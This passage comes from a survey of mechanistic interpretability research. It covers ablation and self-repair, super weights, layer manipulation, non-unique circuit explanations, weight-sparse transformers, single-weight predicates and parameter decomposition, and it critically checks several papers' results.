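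Evidence from language models followed in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), where Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used more than 4,000 directions to describe the activity of the 512 MLP neurons in a one-layer transformer. Most of these directions were easier to interpret than the neurons, which is good evidence that the neurons mix several functions. The number of directions doesn't tell us how many features the model has, because the researchers choose it in advance.

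The individual values of the weights show hardly any of this structure. *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023), a survey of the GPT-2 models by the AI safety company Conjecture, found that the weights in each matrix follow a nearly perfect bell curve without outliers, except in the normalisation layers. Random numbers would look the same, but the matrices' singular values fall off in a pattern that random matrices don't have. Shuffling a matrix's entries would destroy that pattern without changing the bell curve, so what the model has learned is in how the weights are arranged.

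### Removing one part at a time

One way to find out what part of a model does is to remove it and measure the change, which researchers call ablation. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues removed attention layers from a language model with seven billion weights while it recalled facts. Later attention layers often compensated for some of the loss. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also compensated by lowering it less. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches units off, so dropout can't explain this self-repair.

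Self-repair makes ablation misleading. Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit of the right answer, and a later head adds 2 only if the answer isn't already there. Removing the first head lowers the logit by only 1, although that head contributed 3. Removing the second head by itself changes nothing, so it looks useless. Wang and colleagues found such backup heads in GPT-2 small in 2022.

Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), tested single heads in several model families on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. Some of it came from the final normalisation and needs no backup part. For example, suppose the final vector has a component of 6 towards the right answer and 8 in other directions. Its length is 10, so the normalised component towards the right answer is 0.6.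 Removing a head that supplied half of the 6 leaves 3 and 8, which reduces the length to 8.54. The normalised component is then 0.35 instead of the 0.30 we would expect from halving it, so the shorter length makes up about a sixth of the expected loss.

Yet removing a single weight can ruin a model. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Wang and colleagues set one weight in the output matrix of an early MLP in Llama 7B to zero. The model could no longer write sensible text, and it did no better than guessing on standard tests. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights, some larger than this one, lowered its scores by at most a few percentage points. Yu and colleagues found the super weight by running a forward pass and looking for an extreme spike in the activations, since a super weight can't be identified by its size alone.

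The two findings are compatible because the heads and the super weight have different roles. Each head in the self-repair experiments pushes the model towards an answer, and other heads can push the same way. The super weight creates one enormous activation that the residual stream carries through the rest of the network, and the later layers learned to work with it present. No other part of the model produces this activation, so when it is missing, nothing replaces it and the model gives far too much probability to common words such as "the".

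### Skipping, copying and blending layers

Whole layers show the same mixture of robustness and fragility. In *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, Wietrzykowski (2026) changed the layers of SmolLM2-135M, a 30-layer model, without retraining it, and measured its perplexity on ten English sentences. (Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.) He first replaced one layer at a time with the average of the layers before and after it. Perplexity rose by less than 30% for 18 of the 28 layers with two neighbours, but replacing layer 11 raised it to more than 600 times its original value.

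Changing several of the apparently unimportant layers at once did much more damage. Multiplying the weights of nine such layers by 0.9 gave a perplexity of 27, close to normal, but multiplying them by 0.7 gave 928, and by 0.5 gave 86,505. Skipping layers gave 969,198, copying a neighbour's weights gave 545,654, and blending the weights of nearby layers gave 31,333. The paper is inconsistent about whether these last three tests changed two layers or nine, but the model was useless after each of them. A layer that can be removed or altered safely while the others are intact can't necessarily be changed safely along with them, just as Koltcov's agent found for neurons.

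Wietrzykowski also reports that the change in weights from one layer to the next has a correlation of about −0.5 with the following change, for all seven kinds of matrix. He compares this to a standing wave, but unrelated layers would give the same correlation. If W₁, W₂ and W₃ are independent and have the same variance s², then W₂ − W₁ and W₃ − W₂ share only W₂, with opposite signs. Their covariance is −s² and each has a variance of 2s², so their correlation is −s²/(2s²) = −0.5. The result therefore suggests that a weight has no relation to the weight in the same position one layer later. We would expect this, because the order of the neurons in each layer is arbitrary. The lack of relation also means that averaging the weights of two layers doesn't produce a layer whose behavior is between theirs.

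His most surprising claim is that adding noise to layer 14 or 17 improves the model. The perplexities with noise were 19.4 and 18.5, compared with a stated baseline of 22.6. But the paper's thresholds don't fit that baseline. It lists a perplexity of 27.3 as more than 1.5 times the baseline, and 1.5 × 22.6 is 33.9. A baseline of about 18.1 fits the thresholds and most of the paper's percentages. If that baseline is right, adding noise to either layer made the model slightly worse.

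Larger models tolerate some of these changes better. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) skipped and reordered the middle layers of models such as Llama 2 7B, and performance declined gradually. Replacing the middle layers with copies of a single one did more harm than skipping them. Skipping a layer leaves the residual stream unchanged, while a copied layer adds output that the next layers weren't trained on.

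### Several explanations for one network

Even a complete record of what every ablation does may not lead to a single explanation. Take a network that has to decide whether two inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, are different. It has four neurons,

h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), h₃ = ReLU(a − b), h₄ = ReLU(b − a),

and answers "different" if h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ + h₄ is greater than 0.5. For different inputs the sum is 2, and for equal inputs it is 0.

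Someone who deletes h₃ and h₄ finds that the network still gets all four cases right, because h₁ − 2h₂ is 1 for different inputs and 0 for equal ones. They could conclude that the network counts the ones and cancels the count when it reaches two. Someone else deletes h₁ and h₂, finds that the network still works, and concludes that it checks whether either input exceeds the other. The two circuits have no neuron in common. The first circuit can also be read as "or" minus "and", because h₁ − h₂ is "a or b" and h₂ is "a and b".

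Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that this happens in trained networks. They trained small MLPs on logical functions like this one, so that they could list every candidate explanation and check it against the usual criteria. Many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit often had many valid interpretations. When they started instead from an algorithm and searched for activations that match it, they found that several incompatible algorithms matched the same network, and that one algorithm could match it in several places. In statistical terms, the explanations were unidentifiable, meaning that the data couldn't single out one of them. This problem is separate from the symmetries that let many lists of weights compute one function, because here the weights are fixed.

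Méloux and colleagues themselves discuss the reply that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Either circuit is enough to predict the network's answers for inputs of 0 and 1. The proofs about networks that find the largest number remain valid even if another explanation fits equally well.

The reply is right about uses that someone has specified and checked, but the choice of explanation can matter for other uses. For a = b = 0.5, the counting circuit gives 1, which means "different", while the comparing circuit gives 0, which means "same". The whole network's output means "different". The explanations also imply different effects of edits. Under the first one, deleting h₁ and h₂ should disable the network, but the network would still work. An explanation should therefore come with a list of the inputs and edits it is meant to cover.

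### Training with few connections

Ordinary training produces superposition and redundancy, so a different kind of training might reduce them. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). Each neuron has only a few connections, which makes it harder to spread one concept over many neurons.

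The training begins like that of an ordinary model. After each update, the program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the others to zero. It keeps fewer weights as the first half of training proceeds, until about one in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. It also limits the activations, usually leaving one in four non-zero. All the models were trained on Python code.

To measure readability, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, or dense, model that predicts text equally well. Deleting a circuit severely damaged performance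 on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes (such as neurons and single coordinates of the residual stream) and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it raises the logit of the matching mark. The four main parts of the circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model. The team hopes that someone could trace such a circuit without knowing the task.

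Another circuit led to successful predictions. The model has to close a list with "]" or, if the list is inside another one, with "]]". One head averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. In a text of ten tokens, two open brackets give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. In a text of 20 tokens, two brackets give only 0.1, so the model should close a nested list with "]" instead of "]]". Gao and colleagues found that the complete model does make this mistake on long lists. They could also make it write "]]" after a flat list by putting unmatched brackets in a comment. Dense models of similar ability made the long-list error too, which suggests that those models use a similar method.

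This is one of the clearest cases of someone predicting a language model's unseen behaviour from an account of its parts. However, the team chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each, using the task's data. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the team doubts that anyone could trace the circuit without those data.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of the same ability, both to train and to run. Making a model wider with the same number of non-zero weights improves both its ability and its readability, but the team couldn't keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The team thinks the method is unlikely ever to produce a leading model. Some neurons in the sparse models still mix several concepts, especially in harder tasks.

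Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two side by side with "bridges", simple maps that translate the activations of one into those of the other at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These tests changed activations in a small model, so they don't yet provide a readable version of the dense model's weights.

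### Small circuits that mislead

A small circuit can do a task differently from the full model. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models on simple stories and repeated the comparison with dense models. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but only some of the sparse models did on the third. Drori then looked for circuits that should not exist.

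In the real version of one task, the model reads a phrase such as "when Rita left," and continues with "she" or "he". In the nonsense version, the right continuation is "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The model never learned this rule, yet pruning produced a circuit that followed it more than 95% of the time, using about 30 nodes where the real task needed about 10. Selectively deleting nodes can apparently create a new behaviour.

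In another test, Drori pruned a model on sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", for Leo. All the examples used for pruning had one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun for the opposite of the second person's gender. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the required accuracy. When both people had the same gender, many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right word, while the full model gave it 81% on average. This is an example, in a language model, of the problem Méloux and colleagues described, where several circuits fit the tested examples but disagree about others.

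Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. The replication also set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their average values, because this made the circuits smaller. Drori later suspected that it had also made them less faithful. These results don't undermine the bracket circuit, because the errors that Gao and colleagues predicted did occur in complete models.

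### When a single weight matters

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided pruning by studying one weight at a time. Their July 2026 paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short Python function could describe where in a text a given weight matters. They set the weight to zero and found the positions where the model's predictions changed most. A language model, usually Gemini 3 Flash, read the text around those positions and wrote 100 candidate functions. Each function, or predicate, takes the tokens and returns true or false for every position.

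To score a predicate, they compared the model's average prediction error, or loss, in different conditions. Let L₀ be the loss of the intact model and L₁ the loss without the weight. Let L₊ be the loss when the weight is present only where the predicate is true, and L₋ the loss when it is present only where the predicate is false. The score is the smaller of

(L₁ − L₊) / (L₁ − L₀) and 1 − (L₁ − L₋) / (L₁ − L₀).

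The first number is high if the weight has its effect where the predicate is true, and the second is high if it has little effect elsewhere. For example, if L₀ = 2.000, L₁ = 2.010, L₊ = 2.001 and L₋ = 2.008, the numbers are 0.9 and 0.8, so the score is 0.8. A weight passes if its best predicate scores at least 0.75 and is true at no more than half of all positions. The second condition excludes predicates that are true nearly everywhere.

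The table gives the percentage of non-zero MLP weights that passed. The last column counts only weights that passed reliably over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the predicate | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model (Python) | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
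| Pythia-70m, dense (general text) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and learned from the same text. The sparse one has about six times as many describable weights as the dense one. For both dense models, nearly all the predicates that seemed to work failed on new text, so they had mostly described chance patterns in the first sample. This is direct evidence that single weights in ordinary models rarely have a role that can be described briefly.

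One clear success is a weight in Gao's model that matters where the current token is "import" or "from", and this predicate accounts for its whole effect. Other results depended on how much context the predicate used. For a weight in the string-closing circuit, the best predicate that used only the current token scored −0.98, because one token doesn't show whether a string is open. Adding the eight tokens before it raised the score to 0.83. Predicates of this kind can't easily express meaning or grammar, so the test may miss weights that have a clear role. The choice of language model also changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same.

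Even in Gao's model, 85% of the non-zero weights failed the strictest test. Of the weights with a large effect, roughly a quarter passed. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of a sparse model's parameters have explanations, but their count includes the zero weights, which need none. A predicate also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does there. Someone who knows that a weight is active at "import" still doesn't know which next token it makes more likely.

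### Training a model to be easier to edit

A network can be easier to edit without being easier to read. Ropinski and Kranz (2026), in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, rehearsed edits while they trained image classifiers. They had noticed that Claude Opus 5.5 usually edits the last layer, by strengthening the target class and weakening the old one along a direction that separates the images to be changed from the others. Their training repeatedly makes a temporary edit of this kind,

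W′ = W + β(e_t − e_y)dᵀ,

where d is that direction, β is the size of the edit, and e_t and e_y select the rows of the target and the old class. It then adjusts all the network's weights by gradient so that the edit would work on other images of the same concept and leave the remaining predictions alone. Afterwards it discards the edit.

GPT-6 Astra and Opus then edited the finished networks without gradients, using a few example images and at most 20 test runs. The score was the share of targeted images that changed correctly minus the share of other images that changed wrongly. Averaged over nine settings, it rose from 0.63 to 0.74 for Astra and from 0.60 to 0.72 for Opus. Most of the gain came from settings where standard networks were hard to edit. In one such setting, Astra's score rose from 0.46 to 0.79. An older method that rehearses gradient steps reached 0.71 for Astra and 0.68 for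 Opus, and the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

On one bird dataset, Opus's typical edit to the specially trained network was a fifth as large as its edit to a standard one. The training had apparently separated the concepts better in the layer below. Edits still had side effects, lowering accuracy on the full test sets by 3 to 4 percentage points with every training method.

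### Splitting an ordinary model's weights

Parameter decomposition leaves the model unchanged and tries to write its weights as a sum of simple components that are easier to read than single weights. The model should need only a few of these components for any one input. The opening example of this section shows how parameter decomposition can undo superposition. Suppose three neurons have f₁, f₂ and f₃ as their incoming weights. The weight matrix is a sum of three components, one per neuron. On an input of f₁, the neurons receive 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and output 1, 0 and 0 after the ReLU. Deleting the second component, the third or both doesn't change this output, so the input needs only the first. A singular value decomposition can't separate the three components, because it has at most two terms for a matrix with two columns.

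Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the approach, but their first method needed too much computation and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, proposed a cheaper version. The current one is adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, which a team led by the interpretability company Goodfire published in April 2026. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as

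W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ,

where every term in the sum is a rank-one component and Δ is whatever the components fail to cover. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns.

A separate network, trained together with the components, estimates each component's importance at each token as a number g_c between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each component by a number m_c between g_c and 1 and runs the model with the changed weights. A component with importance 1 therefore stays unchanged, while one with importance 0 can be scaled down by any amount or removed. The model's predictions should stay the same for every choice of the m_c values within these ranges.

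The training minimises a weighted sum of five quantities:

- the change in predictions for the most damaging numbers m_c that a gradient search can find
- the change in predictions for random m_c
- the total importance, so that each token needs few components
- a further penalty for components that are important at many tokens, which discourages merging separate functions into one
- the size of Δ.

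The first quantity is new in VPD. It guards against the kind of problem Drori found in pruning. If one component adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, deleting both leaves the logit unchanged, and a method that tests only that deletion would classify both as unimportant. Deleting just one shifts the logit by 5, which exposes the mistake. Trying all combinations of deletions would take far too long, so VPD searches for ones that expose such mistakes.

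As of April 2026, the largest language model decomposed in full with such a method was Goodfire's own four-layer model, which has 67 million weights, one-eleventh as many as Qwen3.5-0.8B. The decomposition covers the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices but leaves out the embedding table and output layer. It produced 9,972 active components, of which an average of 205 matter at any one token. Many respond to recognisable kinds of text. The components in attention layers usually extend over several heads, so a single head may be the wrong unit to read. As a proof of concept, Goodfire also edited components by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

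The decomposition loses much of what the model learned late in training. The original has a loss of 2.71 on new text. With random m_c, the loss is 2.84, which the original had reached after 27% of its training. With only the components that had some importance, the loss was 2.94, which the original had reached after 12%. With stricter cut-offs, that percentage fell to 8%. A small increase in a language model's average error can mean a large loss of ability, and the lost abilities may be the ones an auditor cares about.

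The components also fail under a deliberate search for changes that alter the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues changed only the supposedly unimportant components and measured how far the predictions could move, using the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. They argue that perfect resistance to such a search isn't desirable, because a long enough search can also exploit meaningless noise in a correct decomposition. Nobody has yet established how much resistance is enough, so we can't tell whether the large shift at 160 steps is a fault of the test or a sign that the "unimportant" components affect the model's computation.

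A smaller fault is that some components take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether their input is positive or negative. VPD also needs fewer active parts than transcoders (a popular way of replacing MLPs with simpler functions) for the same accuracy, but this advantage disappears when both methods train on the same objective. In a post announcing the work, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The results justify a larger trial, but they come from a model far too small to show most of the behaviours people want to audit.
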